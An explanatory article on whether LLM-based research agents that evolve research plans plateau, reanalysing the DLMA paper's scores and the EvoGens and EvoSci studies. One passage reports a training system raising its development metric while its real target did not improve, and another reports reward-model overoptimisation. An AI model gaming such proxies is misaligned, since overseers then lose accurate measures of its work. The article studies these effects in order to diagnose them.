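# Do AI research agents stop improving? Plateaus in evolved research plans and their causes

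## What evolving a research plan means, and what counts as a plateau

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to do parts of scientific work, such as searching the literature, proposing a method, writing code, running experiments and drafting a paper. Some of these agents keep a pool of research plans and have the model revise and combine them over several rounds. Each plan describes a problem, a method and the experiments that would test it. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a system for five rounds, found that the plans' mean score stopped rising after the fourth, and inferred a bottleneck on the way to "unlimited self-improvement". Whether that inference holds depends on what levelled off, under which measure, and why.

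### The loop

The program first creates a population, the set of plans it keeps at one time. It gives the model a research problem, usually with papers from a search, and prompts it for a plan. It repeats this until it has enough plans.

The next step is to apply a variation operator, usually a prompt, that makes a new candidate from old ones. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, one operator has the model list a plan's weaknesses, searches for papers relevant to them, and has the model rewrite the plan. Another takes two plans and revises each to include the other's strengths, which produces two new plans. The system can also generate a plan from newly retrieved papers without using the existing pool.

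The program then scores every candidate. The score that decides which candidates survive, the selection signal, may come from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate or compare candidates) or from execution feedback (the measured result of implementing an idea and running the experiment). Selection keeps the *K* candidates with the highest scores, and one round of variation and selection makes a generation. If $P_g$ stands for the population at generation *g* and $V(P_g)$ for the new candidates made from it, then

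$$P_{g+1} = \mathrm{top}_K\left(P_g \cup V(P_g)\right)$$

The system uses elitist selection, in which old plans compete with new ones, so it does not discard a good plan just because it is old. The loop stops after a set number of generations, or when the best score improves by less than a chosen threshold. The highest-scoring plan then goes on to execution.

Under elitist selection, if the program stores each plan's score and *K* stays the same, neither the best score nor the mean can fall from one generation to the next. Because the scale has a maximum, both curves must eventually level off. A pool whose mean starts at 4.0 on a five-point scale can gain at most one point, however many generations it runs.

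### What changes and what stays fixed

In a loop that evolves written plans, only the text changes. The model's weights, the prompts, the judge, the literature search tool and the compute allowed per generation stay fixed. New information can enter only through retrieved papers, because no experiment runs until the evolution is over. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the Mirror Loop study, which tested the extreme case of a loop with no outside information. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own output for ten rounds, and informational change fell by 55% over those rounds. When a single verification step was added in the third round, informational change rose again. A loop with a literature search does receive outside information, but how much depends on what the search returns.

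Other loops evolve ideas and test them by experiment. Chen and colleagues treat FunSearch as the work that established this approach. It evolved programs, scored each one automatically and found improved bounds for the cap set problem in combinatorics. The weights, prompts, evaluation program, compute budget and any access to papers usually stay fixed, but every generation produces new measurements that the loop can add to the next prompt. Each score requires an experiment, so the same budget covers fewer candidates.

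A loop may also evolve the agent's harness, the code around a model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of self-modified agents and validates each modification on coding benchmarks. In principle, such a loop can change prompts, the search procedure and the handling of literature, while the weights, the benchmark and the compute budget normally stay fixed. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all such systems evolve one component and freeze the rest. They mention exceptions, including the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents.

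The survey calls improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and describes it as convergent. It reserves "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it. By these definitions, a loop with a fixed evaluator should level off.

### The mean, the best and the true quality

The population's mean score rises whenever selection drops weak plans, even if no new plan beats the best old one. Suppose one plan scores 4.5 and nine score 3.5, for a mean of 3.6. If near-copies of the leading plan gradually replace the other nine, the mean climbs to 4.5 while the best score stays the same. Conversely, if only the leading plan improves, by one point, the best score rises by 1 but the mean of the ten rises by only 0.1. The mean describes the pool as a whole, but the system executes only the top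 plan, so the best score is more relevant to the eventual output.

A plan's true quality is how good the work would turn out to be if someone carried out the plan and competent people examined the result. Neither curve measures this directly when an LLM judge supplies the scores. Suppose judge scores and true quality both follow normal distributions, with correlation *r*. The plan with the highest judge score then has an expected true quality of *r* times its expected score, both measured in standard deviations above the average, so with *r* = 0.5 the expected gain in true quality is half the expected gain in score.

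The plan the judge scores highest is also rarely the best one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay on the statistics of extremes, simulates how often the same candidate comes top on two correlated measures. At *r* = 0.25, the chance is 58% with two candidates, 18% with ten and 11% with twenty. The correlation has to reach about 0.78 for a 50% chance with ten candidates, and about 0.91 with a hundred. The judge's top choice will still be above average in quality as long as the judge's scores correlate positively with quality.

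The calculation assumes that the correlation still holds after selection, and there is evidence that it may not. Chen and colleagues cite measurements by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. As optimisation against a reward model continued, true quality peaked and then fell. The survey also cites SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with the human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve frontier models tested on it showed a pervasive optimism bias.

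Measured results are safer to rely on than opinions, but they can also stop tracking the target they stand in for. A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model, raised its development metric to record highs while performance on the external target did not improve. The metric's curve alone would not have revealed this. The system detected the mismatch and revised its search policy to count high values of that metric against a candidate.

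### Four ways for a curve to flatten

A plateau is a stretch of generations in which a stated measure no longer rises by more than its noise. With diminishing returns, equal effort still produces gains, but they get smaller and smaller. Without repeated runs, or repeated scoring of the same plans, nobody can tell whether a rise of 0.01 is progress or whether a rise of zero means progress has stopped.

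Scores can stop rising because the scale has a ceiling or because the search has reached its limit. With a ceiling, plans may keep improving without scoring higher, either because most already score near the maximum or because the judge gives only whole and half marks. The search has reached its limit when better plans exist but the loop would not find them, however long it ran, with the same model, operators and selection signal.

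One flat curve is compatible with all four, so telling them apart takes further experiments. Running the loop for many more generations shows whether gains are slow or have stopped. Scoring the same plans on a finer scale, or one with more room at the top, shows whether the original scale had a ceiling. To find a limit of the search, an experimenter can replace one fixed part, such as the model or the judge, and see whether progress resumes.

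### How fast blind sampling slows down

Any slowdown has to be compared with the one that occurs when nothing is wrong. The natural baseline is best-of-N: draw *N* independent plans, keep the best, and learn nothing between draws. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one plan scores at most *x*. Because the draws are independent, all *N* of them score at most *x* with probability $F(x)^N$, as *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), a paper on the fair comparison of neural-network designs, sets out. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, and the expected best follows:

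$$E[\max] = \int x\, N f(x)\, F(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where *f* is the density of a single score. For a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this has no exact general formula, but numerical integration gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. For a thousand, an approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, gives 3.24. For any other normal distribution one multiplies by its standard deviation and adds its mean.

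Going from one draw to ten raises the expected best by 1.54 standard deviations, going from ten to a hundred raises it by 0.97, and going from a hundred to a thousand raises it by 0.73. The expected best never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. That bound grows without limit, but very slowly. Doubling it requires raising the number of draws to the fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000.

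The same arithmetic applies to a program that draws ten independent plans each generation, without using earlier plans to produce them, and keeps the ten best so far. Its expected record after each generation, in standard deviations above the average plan, is as follows.

| Generation | Plans drawn so far | Expected best | Expected mean of the ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
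| 2 | 20 | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.04 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.25 | 1.37 |

Both columns rise steeply at first and then more slowly, although the program cannot improve anything and has hit no obstacle. If the scores of single plans had a standard deviation of 0.25 marks, the fifth generation would add about 0.02 marks to the best score and 0.03 to the mean. Few judges score consistently enough for one run to show a difference that small. Evolution therefore adds something only if revised plans beat an equal number of fresh ones, and a slowdown needs a special explanation only if it comes earlier or is sharper than the one shown here.

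The baseline assumes that scores are normally distributed and that draws are independent, and real systems break both assumptions. Judge scores cluster at certain values and cannot exceed a top mark, so the flattening comes earlier. (A distribution with a long upper tail would delay it.) The draws are rarely independent because one model writes all the plans. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, states that for normal variables with a common mean, reducing the expected squared difference between every pair never raises the expected maximum and generally lowers it. When every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected best shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At ρ = 0.75 that factor is one half, and a hundred such plans have an expected best of 1.25, lower than that of ten independent plans.

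### Candidate causes

Where a curve flattens faster than blind sampling would, at least seven explanations are open, and several can act at once.

- The scale is coarse or saturated, so that a better plan receives the same mark as the plan it improves on.
- The judge tracks quality poorly, and selection favours features, such as fluent or confident writing, that do not make the research better.
- The proposals become alike, which leaves the operators little to combine and makes each new draw worth less.
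- Selection is noisy, so a mediocre plan with one lucky score can hold its place in an elitist pool and keep a better plan out.
- The system cannot implement its more ambitious ideas, and they fail in execution whatever their merit on paper.
- The model is fixed, and every variant comes from the same weights with the same knowledge and the same habits.
- The task has little room left, because the early candidates already come close to the best result that anyone could obtain.

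## The five-generation plateau in Double-Loop Multi-Agent research

Zhang and colleagues reported the plateau in October 2025, in a short passage of a paper mainly about their system, Double-Loop Multi-Agent (DLMA). DLMA takes a research problem stated in a sentence and produces a complete paper. One of the problems was that large language models perform better in some languages than in others. A human team had won an award for work on this problem at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Their method shifts a model's internal representations of weaker languages towards those of stronger ones while the model runs. DLMA's plan was to locate the part of the representation specific to each language and push those parts towards a shared, language-neutral space.

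### How the two loops fit together

The paper frames automated research as a bilevel optimisation problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The outer problem is to choose a plan, and the inner one is to carry out the chosen plan well. If $Q(p, e)$ stands for the quality of the work that results from plan *p* and execution *e*, a problem of this kind has the general form

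$$\max_{p}\; Q\big(p, e^*(p)\big), \qquad e^*(p) = \arg\max_{e}\; Q(p, e)$$

Under this formula, a plan's value is what its best execution would achieve, so a well-written plan has little value if its experiments cannot work.

The leader loop handles the outer problem. Its agents play professors and run on OpenAI's GPT-5 at a temperature of 0.3, a low setting that makes their output vary little between samples. They keep ten proposals for each research problem and evolve them for five generations. The three variation operators are types of meetings. Involvement meetings (10% probability) write a plan from new literature, improvement meetings (30%) revise one plan, and integration meetings (50%) combine two. In the remaining 10% of cases, a plan stays unchanged. A panel of LLM reviewers then scores the candidates, and elitist selection keeps the ten best.

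These settings favour recombination. If each of the ten places in the pool gets one meeting per generation, each generation adds on average one plan written from new literature, or about five over a whole run. Nearly all the other plans descend from the ten proposals the loop started with.

The follower loop, whose agents play doctoral students, executes the highest-scoring plan. It works through a to-do list and revises the list in meetings before and after each step. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check, over the first ten steps, whether the to-do list agreed with what the agents had observed. Agreement fell as the work went on when measured before the meetings, but stayed high when measured after them. The mismatches arose when the agents could not find the references they needed, the algorithm did not suit the problem, or the experimental results differed from those expected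 in the plan.

Observations of this kind are directly relevant to how good a plan is, but DLMA gets them only after it has picked its plan. During evolution, it uses the panel's opinion of a plan's text in place of $Q(p, e^*(p))$, so the plateau is in the panel's opinions of those texts.

### The scores by generation

To examine the leader loop separately, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 12 research problems from a dataset called Plagiarism and had a language model score every generation's plans using the ACL conferences' review form. To guard against bias and randomness in the scores, they also had the model use the review form from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

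| Score | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL mean | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| ACL minimum | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| ACL maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| NeurIPS mean | 4.04 | 4.06 | 4.07 | 4.11 | 4.15 |
| NeurIPS minimum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| NeurIPS maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The Double-Loop Multi-Agent paper reports that improvement "gradually plateaus after the 4th generation", since the mean ACL score is the same in the fifth generation as in the fourth. The paper says this suggests a "bottleneck for LLM-based automated scientific research to achieve unlimited self-improvement".

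The run ended at the fifth generation, so the plateau consists of one interval between two equal means, and it appears only on the ACL form. The mean ACL score rose by 0.07, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00, which looks like a search running out of improvements. On the NeurIPS form the gains were 0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, so the last two generations produced 0.08 of the total rise of 0.11. The NeurIPS scores alone would give no reason to infer a plateau, and might even suggest that evolution was speeding up. Zhang and colleagues introduced the NeurIPS form as a check on the ACL form, but they based their conclusion only on the ACL scores.

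The NeurIPS scores do not establish continued progress either. Each generation has 120 plans, ten for each of 12 problems, so the rise from 4.11 to 4.15 is equivalent to about five plans gaining one point each. If we treat the two generations as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.04. This estimate is rough because successive generations share plans and ancestors, and the published table has no error bars.

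Scoring the same plans several times would have shown how much of the movement in scores comes from the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had LLM judges rate each response ten times, at a higher temperature than DLMA's, and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent one. At that rate, 24 of the 120 plans would have scores that might change if the judge rated them again.

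### How half-point scores hide differences

The ACL scores partly reflect the scale on the review form. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the ACL conferences, asks reviewers for an overall assessment from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A 3.5 means a borderline conference paper, a 4 means a paper that a conference could accept, and a 5 means one to consider for an award, which ACL limits to the top 2.5% of papers.

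Generation 3 has a minimum of 3.5 and a maximum of 4.0. If ratings fall only on half points, every plan in it scored one or the other. Let *s* be the share of plans at 3.5. Then

$$4.0 - 0.5\,s = 3.98 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.04$$

and about 96% of the plans, or some 115 out of 120, were tied at 4.0. This is an inference from the published averages, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the distribution. Rounding of the mean allows anything from 95% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that each plan has a single overall rating and that the table pools the plans of all 12 problems. The minima and maxima fit that assumption, since averages over reviewers or problems would rarely land on exact half points.

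By the same arithmetic, 86% of plans scored 4.0 in generation 2, and at least 72% did in generation 1. Most of the plans GPT-5 wrote at the start therefore already had the score where the curve later settled.

With 96% of plans at the same score, two plans picked at random have a 92% chance of a tie. Selection by score can still remove the last few plans at 3.5 and promote a plan if the judge gives it 4.5 or 5, but every other comparison depends on the tie-breaking rule. The formal model of elitist selection in *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models* (2015) ranks old and new candidates in one list and lets the algorithm break ties in any way. A program that lists older plans first and preserves the order of equals would never admit a new plan that only tied with the old ones, so the pool would stop changing. Random tie-breaking would let the pool keep changing, but with no tendency to improve.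 Under either rule, making a good plan somewhat better would usually not raise its chance of being selected.

How much this limited DLMA depends on the panel's selection scores. If they were as coarse as those in the table, the loop lost most of its guidance by the third generation. If they were finer, the loop could have kept finding better plans, and the flat ACL mean would reflect only how the researchers measured the plans afterwards.

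NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) define an overall score from 1 to 6 in whole points, the range that Zhang and colleagues describe for their NeurIPS form. A 4 means "borderline accept", which reviewers are asked to use sparingly, and a 5 means "accept". From generation 3 onwards every plan scored 4 or 5, so the mean gives the share of plans that scored 5. That share was 7% (about 8 plans) in generation 3, 11% (about 13) in generation 4 and 15% (about 18) in generation 5. Over the same three generations the mean ACL score changed by 0.01.

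Such a difference between forms is unsurprising. *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a study of how to select training data, compared three LLM judges on five scoring formats and found that the number of ties depended on the format rather than the judge.

The table also allows a reading more favourable to the paper, in which the plateau is a true limit of the search. Nearly all the plans may have been of ordinary conference standard, with the loop unable to improve them further. The ACL scale did leave room for higher scores, since it has two steps above 4.0 and the judge awarded a 5.0 in generation 4. The rising share of 5s on the NeurIPS form is evidence against this reading, but only weak evidence, given the noise.

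The forms are also poorly suited to plans. Both conferences wrote them for finished papers, and the ACL form has reviewers assess whether a study sufficiently supports its claims. A proposal has no results, so a judge must guess how well its claims would eventually be supported. Judges might well respond by giving most competent proposals the same safe score, although nobody has tested whether this happened here.

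### What selection does to the mean without better plans

Elitist selection can produce the shape of the ACL curve even if new plans are no better than old ones. Suppose the first pool has eight plans at 4.0 and two at 3.5, for a mean of 3.90. The system then writes ten more plans with the same distribution of scores. The program now has sixteen plans at 4.0 and keeps ten of them. The mean rises to 4.00 and stays there unless the judge gives a later plan a 4.5 or a 5. The curve would show progress followed by a plateau, although the average quality of new plans had not changed.

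The actual curve rose more slowly than the example, to 3.93 in generation 2, and some plans still scored 3.5 at the end. If selection used the scores in the table, a plan at 3.5 could survive only if the loop had found fewer than ten plans at 4.0 for that problem. This suggests large differences between problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that DLMA's papers scored lower on a dataset of less demanding problems than on problems taken from award-winning papers, and concluded that the problem affects the score. The four or five plans at 3.5 in generation 3 could all belong to one problem, while the other eleven pools contained only plans at 4.0. Separate curves for the twelve problems would settle this, but the published table merges them.

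The maximum score also complicates the paper's interpretation of the plateau. On the ACL form it rose from 4.0 to 5.0 in generation 4, just as the mean was flattening. A one-point gain by a single plan out of 120 raises the mean by 0.008, which could account for the whole step from 3.98 to 3.99. DLMA executes only the best plan for each problem, so for at least one problem the fourth generation may have brought the most important gain of the run. The maximum cannot rise above 5.0, and because it is taken across all 12 problems, it gives no information about the best plans for the other eleven.

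That 5.0 may have been a lucky score. A system that stores scores and never re-scores plans would then keep the plan at the top and send it to execution. Evolutionary algorithm researchers have studied this problem using simple mathematical functions with noisy scores. In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024), the elitist algorithm re-scores the current candidate every round to correct an old score that was too high. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes re-scoring as common practice because it stops one extreme error from having a lasting effect.

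*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Re-scoring can make a good parent look bad, so the algorithm replaces it with a worse offspring. Without re-scoring, an inflated score does little harm, because a candidate that deserves the score is usually a small change away and the search soon finds it. Nobody has shown that research plans have this property. If a judge overrates a plan by a full point, there may be no similar plan that deserves a 5.0.

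### Agreement with human experts

Zhang and colleagues compared their LLM evaluation with human judgment. They took 20 system-generated papers, two for each research problem, and had experts decide which paper in each pair was better, using the same criteria as the model. The experts then used these decisions to rank all 20. Spearman's rank correlation between the human and model rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this good alignment and call the LLM evaluation a reliable proxy.

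With only 20 papers, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.75. The check also used finished papers, so it does not cover scores given to plans.

The ranking also gives weaker support to the leader loop because it mixes ten research problems. A judge can do fairly well on such a list by recognising which problems lead to good papers, but the loop needs a judge that can tell apart rival plans for the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 chatbot prompts. A judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 had a correlation of only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and using it to pick the best of four answers captured 21% of the possible gain. It is unknown whether the loss is as large for research plans.

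The paper also notes that the human ratings varied more than the model's, and interprets this as a sign that people distinguish more sharply between plans. That agrees with the half-point calculation. Human reviewers might have given different scores to plans that the model scored alike, and their mean score could have kept rising or levelled off earlier.

### What evolution adds and what it costs

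To measure each loop's contribution, Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn and scored the papers the system wrote on problems taken from award-winning papers. Without evolution, the system started from a single plan written by the model. Without adaptation, it followed a fixed plan, tried to repair errors as they arose, and moved on to the next section of the paper after a set number of failures. Either change lowered the scores on both the ACL and ICLR forms. Evolution helped the excitement and contribution ratings most, while removing adaptation caused the largest fall in soundness.

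This is evidence that the leader loop helps, but it doesn't show that evolving the plans is the reason. The full system chooses from dozens of candidates, while the reduced one must accept the first plan the model writes. Under the best-of-N baseline, choosing the best of ten plans gains 1.54 standard deviations without any revision or recombination. Giving both versions the same number of plans, or the same number of tokens, would separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of having a choice.

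The costs matter for such a comparison. These are the averages per version, without the running time of the experiments:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | 212 | 575,005 |
| Evolution only | 1,016 | 859,461 |
| Adaptation only | 378 | 787,136 |
| Both loops | 1,558 | 1,751,901 |

Adding evolution to a system that already has adaptation takes about 20 more minutes and 965,000 more tokens, which roughly quadruples the time and more than doubles token use. With the tokens used in one full run, the system without evolution could write two papers and submit the better one. If scores were normally distributed, the better paper's expected score would be 0.56 standard deviations above the average for single papers. The ablation does not show whether DLMA beats this alternative. Spending the extra tokens on fresh plans and executing only the best of them might be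 stronger still.

### Experiments that could identify the cause

A longer run is an obvious test and would not have needed much time or compute. Five generations of evolution without the follower loop added 13 minutes and about 284,000 tokens to the simplest version. If time and token use grow in proportion to the number of generations, fifty generations would add a little over two hours and about 2.8 million tokens per problem.

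Results from other evolutionary systems suggest that the extra generations could matter. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for automated planning over 100 iterations. In every planning domain, most of the improvement came within the first five iterations, but the best program appeared later. It appeared at iteration 9 in one domain and at iteration 50 or later in all the others, including iterations 90 and 99 in two of them. These numbers do not carry over to DLMA, because an iteration there need not correspond to a generation of ten plans and the programs were scored on actual runs. But they show that an early slowdown can precede many further improvements. *JANUS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a research agent that learns from experiments, which made further gains after long stretches without a new best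 result, while competing agents levelled off earlier.

More generations would not help if the judge cannot recognise a better plan. One can test for this by holding the pool of candidates fixed and varying only the selection method. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) generated 100 candidate "skills" for an AI agent and measured each one's success rate over 160 test runs. The best candidate succeeded in 57.5% of runs and the average one in 49.2%, so better selection could have improved results. But three ways of using an LLM judge identified the better of two candidates only 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance, so they could not reliably find the improvements the search had already produced.

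A similar test of DLMA would execute all ten final plans for several problems and compare the results with the panel's ranking. This would take far more work than scoring text, since every plan needs its own experiments. The results could also be misleading because, as the paper acknowledges, DLMA's coding agent sometimes produces an implementation that differs from its description, so a good plan could still get a poor result. An easier first step would be to have a judge compare plans from all five generations in pairs, without knowing which generation each came from. If plans from the fifth generation beat those from the third more often than chance, the ACL form was missing progress. *The Format is the Filter* found that judges favour a candidate because of its position in the comparison, but presenting every pair in both orders would expose much of that bias.

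Repeating the run with another model would test whether GPT-5 causes the plateau. A higher temperature or more involvement meetings would test whether too little variety in the loop causes it. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, nor one that replaces the judge.

The paper's conclusion nevertheless extends to LLM-based research in general. It rests on one model with one set of prompts, tested on 12 problems, and the mean failed to rise only once, on one of two forms. The loop also improved only a pool of texts without changing the system that wrote them, so the experiment involved no self-improvement that a bottleneck could limit.

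## Evolving ideas for novelty and diversity: EvoGens, EvoSci and repeated prompting

The DLMA plateau was in a judge's opinion of quality. A loop can also stall by repeating itself, so some researchers measure how much an evolving pool of ideas differs from the existing literature and how much the ideas differ from one another. *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures over three generations, called "turns" in the paper. The system evolves short research ideas rather than full plans.

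### How EvoGens changes and selects ideas

EvoGens starts from a published paper and ten of its most relevant references. GPT-4o-mini writes an initial pool of ideas, each with a title, motivation, description, method and rationale. GPT-5-mini then rates every idea from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. The overall score weights innovativeness at 25%, feasibility and significance at 20% each, clarity at 15%, and effectiveness and generalizability at 10% each. With these weights, an idea that gains one point for innovativeness and loses two for effectiveness gets a slightly higher overall score.

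The program mutates every idea in the pool in a way that depends on the idea's rank. For the top two fifths, it prompts the model to look for closely related literature that could refine the idea. For the middle two fifths, it prompts the model to look for adjacent or less explored topics, and for the bottom fifth, distant or unconventional ones. The model writes a search plan, which the program runs on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The model then rewrites the idea using the retrieved papers.

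In the next step, crossover, the model combines pairs of ideas. To choose the pairs, the program converts the old and mutated ideas into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It groups them into 30 clusters, takes the highest-scoring idea from each, and pairs ideas that are far apart. One generation can produce 80 mutated ideas and 30 crossovers from a pool of 40.

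Unlike DLMA, which used elitist selection, EvoGens keeps no old idea unchanged. It can therefore lose its best idea, and its averages can fall. EvoGens clusters the new ideas and keeps the highest-scoring one from each cluster, so a mediocre idea can survive if its cluster contains nothing better. This selects for variety as well as score.

### Measuring novelty and diversity with embeddings

Both measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. If $a_i$ is one of *n* ideas and $r_{ij}$ is one of the reference papers for that idea, then

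$$\text{Novelty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_j \mathrm{sim}(a_i, r_{ij}) < 0.4\right]$$

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{j \neq i} \mathrm{sim}(a_i, a_j) < 0.8\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Novelty is therefore the share of ideas whose similarity to every reference paper is below 0.4. Diversity is the share whose similarity to every other idea in the pool is below 0.8.

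Under these definitions, forty ideas that form twenty pairs of near-copies have a diversity of zero, although the pool contains twenty distinct ideas. A published idea can count as novel if the publication is not among the reference papers, and so can an idea unrelated to the field.

### What three generations can establish

Diversity rose from 0.35 in the first generation to 0.53 in the second and 0.55 in the third. Novelty fell from 0.42 to 0.38, then rose to 0.40. Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to diminishing returns "under the current operator design and computational budget" and consider this more likely than an exhausted search space. They interpret the dip in novelty as a shift from introducing new variations to recombining existing concepts.

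That reading is plausible, but three generations are too few to favour it over the alternatives. They give only two changes in each measure, and an exhausted space could produce the same numbers. In a pool of forty, a rise of 0.02 amounts to less than one idea. Averaging over many source papers could make such a small change meaningful, but the published table has no error bars, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how stable the search is across repeated runs.

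A separate test in their paper gives a hint about the noise. They varied the number of parents used for crossover, and with thirty parents, as in the main experiment, novelty was 0.38 rather than 0.40. If the settings were otherwise the same, the two runs differed by as much as the last two generations did.

Li and colleagues set the number of generations at three partly so that EvoGens would produce about as many ideas as the systems they compared it with. They report quality only for the final ideas, so the results do not show whether ideas improved from one generation to the next.

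### Fresh papers without directed search

The ablation compares versions of EvoGens with parts removed.

| Version | Novelty | Diversity | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Random pairs for crossover | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| No crossover | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| No rank-based mutation | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Removing rank-based mutation cut novelty from 0.40 to 0.06. Without it, the system still retrieved six papers for each mutation but used the same search prompt and temperature for every idea. New literature was therefore not enough to move ideas away from the reference papers, and the model also needed instructions on where to search.

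This result is partly due to how novelty is measured, because novelty means distance from the reference papers and two of the three mutation prompts tell the model to search further away. Li and colleagues credit the mixture of prompts rather than the most radical one, but they did not test a version that gave every idea the most radical prompt. Diversity stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in all five versions. Features they share, such as retrieval and the rule of keeping one idea per cluster, may account for most of this diversity.

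Relative quality barely changed when novelty fell sharply. The full system scored 0.21 for relative quality, within the 0.13 to 0.24 range of the four earlier idea generators in the main comparison, although none of those exceeded 0.10 for novelty or 0.42 for diversity. Li and colleagues claim only comparable quality.

The relative quality measure could not have detected a general improvement anyway. It comes from a tournament with five rounds, in which DeepSeek-V3 picks the better of two ideas and each win earns a point. Relative quality is the share of a system's ideas that reach five points. The results fit a tournament in which every idea starts with one point, so that five points means at least four wins. If each round pairs ideas with equal scores, half of every score group wins, and the share of all ideas with four or five wins is

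$$\frac{5 + 1}{2^5} = 18.75\%$$

however good or bad the ideas are. The five systems in the main comparison average 18.6%, and so do the five versions in the ablation. One system can gain only if another loses, so if every idea became twice as good, the average would stay the same.

### EvoSci and the gains after the first batch

*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) scored the quality of ideas over a longer run. Its system evolves the concepts that agents derive research problems from, rather than the ideas themselves. It builds a map of scientific disciplines from Wikipedia and clusters each discipline's concepts. A mentor agent uses the most relevant cluster to write research problems, and a team of researcher agents develops ideas for them.

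A reviewer agent then scores each idea for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, and suggests improvements. The program keeps concepts that led to highly rated ideas and removes those of low value. It also swaps concepts between clusters and adds new or rare ones. The mentor writes the next set of problems from the revised clusters, so the reviewer's scores affect which problems the agents work on.

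Xiong and colleagues ran ten rounds on each of ten topics, with five ideas per round. They grouped the 50 ideas for each topic into batches of ten and had LLM reviewers score them on forms modelled on those of ICLR and NeurIPS. For each topic they compared the first batch with one later batch. These are the mean scores for nine of the topics:

| Topic | Later batch | Novelty | ICLR overall | NeurIPS overall |
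|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level language models | 2 | 4.4 → 4.7 | 4.6 → 4.5 | 3.4 → 3.9 |
| Earthquake prediction | 3 | 4.8 → 5.1 | 4.2 → 4.6 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| Diffusion models on 2D data | 2 | 4.9 → 5.4 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| 3D scene models (TensoRF) | 4 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 4.2 → 4.4 | 3.4 → 3.7 |
| Neural networks for materials science | 5 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 4.3 → 4.2 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| Sketch generation | 5 | 5.8 → 5.1 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 3.5 → 3.7 |
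| Small language models (NanoGPT) | 3 | 5.2 → 5.4 | 4.7 → 4.8 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| Convolutional networks on several datasets | 4 | 5.2 → 5.1 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 3.7 → 3.6 |
| Epidemic modelling | 5 | 4.7 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 4.2 | 3.6 → 3.2 |

Scores on the NeurIPS form rose for seven of these nine topics, with the largest gains in character-level language models and earthquake prediction. Scores on the ICLR form rose for only five. Xiong and colleagues conclude that quality improved after the first batch in most topics, particularly those with less explored concepts, and that engineering topics converged early.

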